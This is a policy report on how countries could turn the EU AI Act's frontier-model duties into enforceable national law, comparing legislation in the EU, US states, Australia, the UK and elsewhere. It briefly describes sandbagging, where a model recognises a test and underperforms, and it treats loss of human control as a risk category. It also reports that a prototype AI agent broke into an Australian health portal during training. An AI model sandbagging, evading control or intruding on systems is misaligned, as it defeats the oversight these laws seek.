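# Turning frontier AI evaluation, security and monitoring duties into enforceable national law

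## The EU duties and what makes a duty enforceable

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. It requires the few companies that train these models to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, monitor them after release, and report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. EU officials gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

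Most countries have no comparable law. A company usually trains a frontier model in one country and offers it online in nearly every other, so people in Kenya or Chile use models whose safety depends on duties that another legislature wrote. The EU's duties apply to foreign companies, because Article 2 of the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the risks that a company must assess are risks "at Union level", and its reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office must keep the reports confidential, and Chile's government has no right to see them. A company that keeps a model off the EU market does not have to report on it to the AI Office at all.

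Other countries could reasonably rely on the EU's rules for testing, but not for enforcement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that training a frontier model costs so much that companies are unlikely to build separate versions for separate jurisdictions. If so, a model that has passed its tests for the EU has passed them for every country. But only the Commission can demand the results, decide that they are inadequate and order the company to do better, and it will make those decisions with European interests in view.

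### Models, weights, tests and monitoring

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU's guidance on these models, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Independent experts finished drafting the chapter in July 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. EU law calls the category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to it once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (its training compute). The developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available, which EU law calls the "provider".

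Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, which for practical purposes are the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and remove the developer's safeguards. A law on frontier AI therefore has to address break-ins and disloyal staff as well as software.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or break into computer systems. Evaluators may ask the model expert questions about pathogens or test whether it can break into a practice network. They may also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused due to its safety training, had poor tools, or recognised the test and underperformed (known as sandbagging). Evaluators therefore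 try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Without elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Post-deployment monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release, and acting on what turns up. Methods include user reports, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, because a model's abilities change when the developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it use more computing power on each task.

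### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act applies to developers of models with systemic risk. They must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
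3. keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The four duties kept their original wording after the AI Omnibus, the amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of that date. The Omnibus changed a good deal else in the Act, including postponing the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported.

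Article 55 does not list post-deployment monitoring as a separate duty. A lawyer can infer one, since a developer can hardly assess the risks of a model's "use" or keep track of incidents without monitoring the model. But a country that copies Article 55 word for word will get no express monitoring duty, and it will also get imprecise terms such as "adequate", "state of the art" and "undue delay". CSET fairly described the Act as "relatively vague" on how developers should carry out the duties. A company that wants to comply cannot tell from Article 55 what it must have done by which date.

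### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and a developer that follows them takes a sequence of steps starting well before release.

The developer first writes a safety and security framework, a rulebook for assessing, limiting and accepting serious risks from all its models. The framework sets out risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The framework also states when during development the developer will run quick interim tests, who within the company is responsible for each risk, and when the developer estimates a future model will pass the highest tier reached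 so far. The developer must sign off the framework at least two weeks before release and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. The AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five business days of the sign-off. The developer chooses its own limits, but CSET saw the value of tiers in their timing, because a developer that has disclosed its limits to the regulator in advance cannot quietly move them when a launch is near.

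The developer must then complete a full risk assessment before release. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers outside information, runs capability evaluations, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It compares the result with its tiers and adds a safety margin in case the model is more capable than the tests showed or users bypass the safeguards. The developer may go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

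The developer must submit its findings to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time of release. In the report, the developer justifies its decision and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which an official can check later. The report also contains all the relevant evaluation results, an account of how the testers obtained them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Readers can use this information to judge the scores.

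A gap in the European Commission's chapter lets a developer submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly submits an interim report giving its reasons for release. The public can therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results.

After release, the developer monitors the model and updates the report whenever something undermines the case for having released it, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool, or a better test method that casts doubt on the old scores. If the developer plans a change that would undermine that case, it must complete a new assessment before the change goes live. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.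 It reviews the framework at least once a year and keeps its documentation on each model for at least ten years from release.

### What signing the Code does

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter only. Meta is not listed.

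A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign has the same four duties but must show by other means that it meets them, for example with a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) sets out these terms and adds that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

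It is easy to overstate how much protection a signature gives. CSET wrote in July 2025 that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. The Omnibus contradicts this. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no such presumption; under Article 55 only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, does that. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. (Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code of practice, a leftover that other countries should not borrow.)

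The Commission enforces Article 55, not the Code itself. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance and has to find another, but on the wording of the Act, the breach alone does not break the law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, says that the Code's evaluation standards would become enforceable in August 2026, which is true only indirectly, through Article 55.

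The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Between those dates, the office could engage with developers informally but not compel them, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

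Enforcement has begun with a small staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 people, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for that team.

### Six questions for any duty

For a year, then, the EU had duties that bound companies and that no official could enforce. A missing power is only one way for a duty to fail. A drafter can look for the others by putting six questions to the text:

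1. Who must act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must they do, and by when?
4. What record proves that they did it?
5. Who can check the record?
6. What follows from a breach?

Each gap gives a reluctant company a different way to avoid the duty. If the text doesn't name who must act, two companies in the same group can each say the other is responsible. If it has no trigger, a company can always say it doesn't have to act yet. Drafters most easily forget the question about records, but the European Commission's chapter gives a good reason to ask it early. By the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may already have been scattered or overwritten. The law therefore has to require companies to make records beforehand, so that a regulator has something to inspect.

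The table applies the questions to the EU's duty to evaluate models, first as written in the Act and then with the detail the Code adds.

| Question | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same companies, if they have signed |
| What triggers the duty? | No particular event | Release on the EU market; later, anything that materially undermines the case for release |
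| What must they do, and by when? | Evaluation that reflects the state of the art; no date | Full assessment before release, with enough time for testing (20 business days for most risks) |
| What record proves it? | Documented adversarial testing; evaluation results in the technical documentation | Model Report by the time of release; documentation for ten years |
| Who can check? | The AI Office | The AI Office |
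| What follows from a breach? | Orders and fines | Loss of the Code as proof of compliance |

The Act clearly sets out who must act, who checks compliance and what the penalties are, but its timing requirements are weak. The Code has strong requirements for timing and records but no sanction of its own. In Europe, the two work together. A country that copies Article 55 alone gets a duty with no deadline. If a country merely invites companies to follow the Code, nobody can enforce the Code's deadlines there.

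Vague duties have an advantage, because test methods go out of date quickly and a statute that named today's tests would soon require the wrong ones. For this reason, the Code calls for its terms to be read in light of their purpose, so that the text survives changes in the technology. But vague duties also make a breach harder to prove. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", and it defines best practice by what developers of these models accept among themselves. An official who alleges poor testing must therefore first establish what the industry regards as good testing. The sensible compromise is to leave the test method open and specify the parts that a better test would not make obsolete: the event that triggers the duty, the deadline, the contents of the record and how long the company must keep it.

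### A worked example

The sentence "developers should test their models adequately" fails all six questions. "Should" makes it advice, "developers" includes a student with a small model on a laptop, and "adequately" is a matter of opinion. The sentence also doesn't set a time for testing, require a record, assign anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for ignoring it.

Some of the repairs are quick. "Should" becomes "must", and "developers" becomes "the developer of a covered model", where "covered" refers to whatever line the law draws elsewhere. The release of the model can serve as the trigger, because it is a public event with a date. "Adequately" takes more work, since it has to give way to things that an inspector can count or read, and the Code has usable figures for several of them. With those figures the sentence becomes a short section of a statute:

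> (1) The developer of a covered model must complete a capability evaluation before it first makes the model available in this country, and again before it releases any change that materially increases the model's capabilities. (2) The evaluation must test whether the model can give serious help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a large-scale cyberattack or with mass manipulation, and whether it can evade human control. The developer must give its own testers and at least one independent evaluator no less than 20 business days each with the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. (3) By the day of release the developer must send the regulator a report of the methods and results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. It must keep the underlying records for ten years. (4) The regulator may require the developer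 to produce those records and to provide access to the model so that the regulator can repeat any test. (5) A developer that releases a model or a change without completing the evaluation, or that sends a false or incomplete report, is liable to a civil penalty. The regulator may order it to withdraw the model until it complies.

Subsection (1) specifies who must act and when. Subsection (2) describes the work, subsection (3) requires a record of it, and the last two cover checking and breach. The section is several times as long as any of the four duties in Article 55. Most of the extra length lets a court decide a dispute without first deciding what good testing is.

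Several of these choices are debatable. The European Commission's chapter offers 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks. Making that a legal minimum gives the inspector something to verify, but it delays a developer whose model needs only a week of tests. An independent evaluator (a tester whom the developer neither employs nor controls) may be hard to find, and Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin. The Code excuses a developer that has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. A statute needs a similar exception, or developers will sometimes be unable to comply. If the report is due on the day of release, officials can't read it before the public gets the model, so a government that wants them to do so must set an earlier deadline.

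The word "materially" is still vague. A drafter can narrow it by listing the changes that count, such as further training, new tools or more computing power per task, but should probably accept that some judgement will remain. A developer could also obey every line and still run poor tests for 20 days. The random samples and the power to repeat a test are meant to catch this, but they will work only if the regulator employs people who can run the tests themselves.

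## Choosing the form of the national law

A legislature that wants frontier developers to test and secure their models can write the details into a statute, or pass a short statute and leave the details to a regulator. It can bind each developer to its own published safety rules, or add frontier models to an existing cybersecurity or product law. It can also pass no law and ask companies for promises. The choice determines how quickly officials can correct the rules, how precisely a company can tell what it must do, and how easily it can produce the required documents without making its models any safer.

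Most attempts to make these duties law are recent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared six U.S. state bills, some of them now law, with the EU's Code of Practice as of June 2026. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte has proposed a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Place | Instrument | Form | Status |
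|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Developer's own framework made binding | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Developer's own framework made binding | Signed December 2025; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Binding framework plus compulsory outside evaluation | Approved by June 2026 |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | Binding framework with federal minimum content | Bill of July 2026 |
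| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Broad statute with details in decrees | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia | AI standards legislation | Short list of duties, standards to follow | Announced November 2026; no bill yet |
| United Kingdom | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Extension of cybersecurity law | Government clause tabled October 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Cooperation without penalties | In force since 2025 |
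| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Broad statute | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Broad statute | Passed the Senate December 2024; still in the lower house at the end of 2025 |

(CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of California's law, but that is New York's date.)

### Copying the EU duties into a statute

Copying Article 55 takes little drafting, but parliament must then pass another act to change any of the wording. The EU likewise needed a full amending regulation, the Omnibus, to adjust its own Act. The copied duties would also be as vague as the originals.

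A drafter could fix the vagueness by copying the Code of Practice into a schedule, which would make its deadlines binding. But the Code was written for companies that had chosen to sign it, and it relies on them to read its terms cooperatively. In a statute, the same wording would have to withstand challenges from developers' lawyers, and testing practices from July 2025 would remain the law until parliament replaced them.

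Under this form, a developer can easily comply on paper only. It could send the national regulator its EU report with a new cover page, and an official would have little ground to object if the duty were only to test "adequately".

Bills as broad as the EU's also take a long time to pass. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, and the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it a year later. Both bills covered everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, as well as powerful models, which probably gave many more industries a reason to oppose them. South Korea did pass a broad law, but a country whose main worry is frontier models can avoid most of this opposition with a narrow bill.

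Even a narrow bill can fail if its requirements are too heavy. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator that left out those provisions. CSIS found this pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and the ones closest to existing industry practice became law.

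### Leaving the details to a regulator

Parliament can pass a short statute that sets out who has duties, what those duties are in outline and the consequences of ignoring them. A regulator or minister then issues the standards. South Korea's AI Basic Act takes this approach for large models. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, but leaves a presidential decree to set the computing threshold and a ministry to decide how developers must comply. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The EU's duties likewise took effect before companies could be punished for breaching them.

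Australia plans to take this route. Its earlier policy, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes, was to bring in targeted laws as harms emerged. In July 2026 the government set up an office to "design and legislate" a national AI standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Then, on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six obligations for frontier developers. As So reported in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), they must:

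1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models;
3. inform the government of cybersecurity incidents;
4. permit independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. keep up with standards and rules as these change with the technology.

These are headings for a bill that does not exist yet. The government has set no date for the bill and no penalty amounts, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Although So wrote that the government had already established the AI safety regulator, EconoTimes described it as a proposal, and a parliamentary committee still did two weeks later, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

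The accounts also differ on the third obligation. So's version covers "cybersecurity incidents", while EconoTimes describes companies reporting incidents generally. A duty limited to cybersecurity incidents would not cover a model that gives someone real help with a pathogen without any computer being broken into. An official review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, but EconoTimes noted that this recommendation is separate from the six obligations, so the drafters will have to combine the two.

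Of the developers' obligations, the duty to follow standards "as updated" matters most for the form of the law, because it would let the regulator tighten a test or a deadline in months. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would review them at least once a year. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, not lower them, so regulation alone could not extend the law to more companies.

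A short statute can be very imprecise until the standards exist to make it precise. The simplest protection is to put minimum requirements in the statute itself. The FRONTIER Act lists what a framework must address, and the duty to have a framework starts a year after enactment whether or not the Under Secretary has met the 180-day deadline. An Australian bill without such a list would leave developers with six headings and no work to do until the new regulator had hired staff, consulted and published standards.

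Companies will find it harder to comply only on paper here than under a law that copies Article 55, because officials can change the checklist if they see companies meeting it without improving anything. But officials need enough technical knowledge to notice when this is happening.

According to So, Australia's legislation will also cover copyright and renewable energy for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) called copyright a major point of contention. Including it creates an avoidable risk, because a dispute over copyright could delay safety duties that few people oppose for years.

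### Making a developer's own framework binding

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to write a safety and security framework, publish it and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, which is not true of one that breaks a commitment in the EU's Code.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind California's version. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The phrase "trust but verify" goes back to a report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

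A law that binds developers to their own frameworks adapts faster than any other binding form, since a developer can rewrite its framework in an afternoon. This freedom to set their own terms is also the law's main weakness. One developer might promise to run "appropriate" cyber tests before release, while a competitor promises not to release any model that can break into a defended network unaided until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Only the competitor's promise is specific enough for anyone to show that it was broken. The law therefore rewards developers for writing vague frameworks, and over time it will probably make all the frameworks vaguer.

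A law can stop developers from leaving important topics out of their frameworks by setting minimum content. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework to explain, among other things, which risk thresholds the developer uses, how it tests whether a model has crossed them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it secures the model weights. Omitting any of these would be unlawful, but a developer could still set very high thresholds and comply by explaining them clearly.

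The bill therefore requires two kinds of outside check. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to establish whether it had complied with its framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework was good enough. A national law needs both checks, because a developer can comply fully with an inadequate framework. However, the bill's definition of "good enough" is weak. The test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases can assign almost any value to those benefits.

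Drafters should also control when a developer may change its own rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days afterwards to publish a justification, so it could relax a limit and release a model before explaining the change. A national law could close this gap by allowing a relaxed limit to take effect only 30 days after publication, and never for a model whose evaluation has already begun. Developers could still tighten limits immediately.

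When legislators negotiate, they tend to give up mandatory third-party evaluation first. CSIS recorded that New York's bill began with this requirement and lost it before signature. California added it to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text omits it. Illinois kept it. New York also left out whistleblower protection, which California included. Because the state laws differ, a country that borrows from "the American model" has to choose which state's law to follow.

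### Federal pre-emption in the United States

These state laws may not last. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then proposed steering federal money away from states with "onerous" AI rules, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace "cumbersome" state laws.

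An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. EconoTimes reported that Democrats, who take control of Congress that month, were preparing their own bills on AI testing.

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies in a race with China. CSIS replied that the states have been useful laboratories and that a federal law should take over what worked. Both positions lead to one national law, but they differ on whether it sets a floor, which Illinois could exceed by keeping its compulsory evaluations, or a ceiling, which would abolish them.

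Australia, Brazil and Canada are also federations, so their drafters should settle this question in the text of the law. Any foreign country that plans to accept documents prepared under California or Illinois law should also specify what happens if those laws cease to apply.

### Extending cybersecurity or product law

The United Kingdom has chosen a faster way to start. In October 2026 ministers announced that they would consider the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses under a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Days later the government tabled a new clause. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run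 tests and impose sanctions if they refuse.

Smith objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. The objection is fair, because a government that adds frontier AI to a bill nearing completion saves a year or two but loses most of the debate that would have exposed bad drafting.

Cybersecurity law is also a poor fit because it protects essential services from disruption. As Smith described the clause, it would cover a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company or a data centre uses its model. It might therefore not cover the developer of a model with dangerous biological knowledge if no essential service used that model. A developer could also comply on paper by obtaining a good security audit, which would establish that its network is hard to break into but not what its model can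 do.

Product safety law fits frontier AI poorly for a different reason. It usually requires a finished product to be safe when it goes on sale, but developers keep changing models after release, and a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The Straits Times reported that the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026 was a prototype in training.

On 18 November, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported to the House of Commons that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). They listed ten gaps. The cybersecurity clause could help with some of them, such as access to models, but would do much less for others, including the missing definition of acceptable risk and weak protection for whistleblowers. Extending cybersecurity law makes sense for the duty to secure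 model weights and for reporting break-ins, but on its own it would cover only one of several frontier risks.

### Relying on voluntary pledges

Governments can agree a pledge within weeks and revise it whenever the signatories meet. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, which six countries and ten companies signed, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. As The Next Web reported, it sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

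An earlier pledge gives some evidence of how well companies keep voluntary commitments. In May 2024 twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing safety frameworks. CSIS cited a public scorecard of how well the companies had kept them, which gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. The grades depend on the judgement of the people who run the scorecard, but no regulator could have acted even if the companies had scored worse.

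Voluntary arrangements give governments access to models, sometimes earlier than a law would. The British AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, depends on developers' cooperation, and the committee of MPs called its work invaluable. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five companies. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered compulsory review before release, but the order it issued in June was voluntary. Japan put a similar approach into statute with its AI Promotion Act of 2025, under which companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines if they don't.

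The British committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. If government testers think a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company decides. A pledge is useful while a bill is being prepared, and its text can serve as a first draft of the duties, but a regulator cannot enforce it.

### What a country cannot copy from the EU

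The EU duties rely partly on arrangements outside the text of Article 55, most clearly the AI Office. A national law must name a body to receive reports, give it powers and pay for its staff. A safety institute may supply the expertise, but the country must decide whether the institute should also enforce the law. Australia intends to separate the two roles, with a regulator working alongside its AI Safety Institute. Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them, but a small country may not find enough qualified people for two organisations.

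The Code also has no legal effect outside the EU unless a national law gives it one. The drafter has to state what that effect is. For example, the law could treat following the Code as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of compliance.

Whistleblower protection is easy to miss because the AI Act relies on a separate EU directive that protects people who report breaches of many kinds of law. CSIS noted that the Code itself offers only basic whistleblower measures. A country that copies the Act and the Code but has no general whistleblower law will leave a laboratory employee who reports a faked test exposed to dismissal. Such a country must write the protection into the new law and should cover contractors too, since outside firms do some of the testing.

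Market size is harder to replace. A developer would be reluctant to give up a market of 450 million Europeans, but it could postpone a release in a small country with little loss. According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and called for the country to attract training computers. The committee that advised the Australian government in October proposed requiring developers that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

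Most countries have no such bargaining chip. They can lower the cost of compliance instead, by asking for documents that developers already have.

### Accepting documents made for another regulator

A national law can recognize foreign compliance by accepting documents or tests that a company prepared for another country's law. Otherwise, thirty countries might each demand a slightly different report on the same model, and the company's safety staff would spend their time reformatting test results. Recognition also gives a small regulator a full set of documents from the start. The law should require the developer to supply them, because the AI Office must keep its copies confidential, while the developer can send its own documents to anyone.

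| EU filing | What a national regulator can accept | What it must still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | The complete, unredacted text | Confirmation that it covers every model offered in the country; a named person who answers for it |
| Model Report | Test methods, scores, samples and the case for release | Differences between the tested version and the one on sale; risks specific to the country |
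| Report updates | The same text, on the day the AI Office receives it | Changes made only for the national market |
| Serious incident report | The description and the corrective measures | Direct notice, with the effects on people and systems in the country |
| Signature of the Code | Background information | Everything else |

Some risks are specific to a country. Safeguards that work in English or French may fail in Amharic, and a regional power grid may run on old equipment that no European evaluator considered. A regulator could ask only for a short supplement on these risks, which a developer should be able to write in days.

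The drafter's most important choice is whether the law should accept the Model Report as a document or treat compliance in Europe as compliance at home. Under the first approach, the national regulator can still read the report and find the testing poor. Under the second, the regulator gives up that judgement, and the country also takes on the gaps in the EU's rules. The Code sometimes allows a late Model Report, so a country that waited for the European filing might receive it weeks after its own citizens had started using the model. And when a company keeps a model off the EU market, there may be no European file to accept.

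Foreign law also changes. If the national statute refers to EU requirements "as amended", EU legislators can weaken the statute without a vote in the national parliament. If it instead refers to the requirements as they stood on a fixed date, it will gradually diverge from what companies file. A workable compromise is to let the regulator list acceptable foreign documents by notice and remove any of them quickly.

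California's SB 53 has a narrow version of this arrangement. A state agency may designate federal rules on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's own, and a developer may then choose to follow those instead. A developer that fails to meet the federal rule it chose violates California's law. A national law should likewise make such failures violations of its own terms. For example, if a developer submits to Kenya a document it wrote for the EU, a false statement in that document must be an offence under Kenyan law. Otherwise, the Kenyan regulator could not act on it.

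### Whether Brussels exported these laws

The laws already resemble each other, which makes recognition easier. All nine texts that CSIS compared cover safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS argued that the laws became similar by evolving together rather than through the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread when companies and governments elsewhere adopt them.

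The study has good evidence on the American states. The first influential text was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models. Most state bills took their computing threshold from that order rather than the lower European one. Some experts were also involved on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code, while Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the Code and California's policy report. Distinctively European features did not spread to the states. No American bill in the study covers large-scale manipulation, and a provision in SB 53 that faintly resembled the EU's power to designate smaller models was dropped.

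Shared experts could have spread ideas between the laws, but their involvement doesn't show in which direction. Within the United States the direction is sometimes clear, and the similarities look more like copying than independent development. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but New York then rewrote its definition of covered companies to match California's. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's wording when it requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Ziosi also described the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California.

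CSIS also could have given more weight to the companies' role. Several had published safety frameworks before any legislature required one, and Anthropic circulated a model text in 2025 to influence legislators. That text contained no security measures, which surprised CSIS. If the requirements these laws have in common are mostly things the industry was already willing to do, the laws' agreement is weak evidence that those requirements are sufficient.

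Six of the nine texts were American state bills, and none was the law of an Asian, African or Latin American country. The study therefore cannot show whether the EU influenced South Korea or Brazil, and CSIS noted that the process lacked voices from the Global South. A drafter in Kenya or Chile can expect developers to accept the common core without much protest, but it was written without those countries in mind and will miss local risks.

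### Disclosure first or binding standards first

Ziosi described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Carnegie proposal starts with disclosure and verification, which produce the evidence for stricter rules later. In an October 2026 report, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute also favoured starting with disclosure. Australia wants binding standards from the start, under a regulator that can impose heavy penalties. The British committee went further by proposing a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as well as narrower measures.

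Opponents of early rules worry most about losing access to new models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith argued that Britain has no frontier developers of its own and needs the newest models to find software flaws before attackers do. These delays are a real drawback, but the figures do not show that frontier safety law caused them. Britain had no such law when 7% of releases were delayed or withheld there. The additional four percentage points in the EU may be due as much to its privacy and competition rules as to the AI Act.

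The argument for disclosure also has a weakness, because disclosure alone does not produce evidence of events that companies would rather not discuss. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal in June, and the company told the government in September by writing to a general inbox. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the Australian inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting. A government that wants to learn before it regulates must first make reporting an enforceable duty.

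Drafters can resolve much of the dispute by sorting the duties according to how much harm a mistake would do. Parliament can impose record-keeping and incident-reporting duties at once, because a badly designed rule would only waste some staff time. Limits on what a model may be able to do are riskier, since a bad one could block a useful product or let a dangerous one through, and nobody yet knows how to set them well. These limits belong in standards that a regulator can revise, and until those are ready the law should hold each developer to its own published limits. This arrangement needs a short statute, a minimum list of duties that applies from the first day, and a regulator with the power to replace a developer's limits when they prove too loose.

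## Deciding which developers are covered and reaching those abroad

A frontier AI statute must define which few companies it covers out of the many thousands that build or adapt AI. Most of those few will have no office in the country writing the law. Drafters can use training compute, training cost, revenue or measured capability as the test. They can also let a regulator designate a particular model or company.

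### What each test measures

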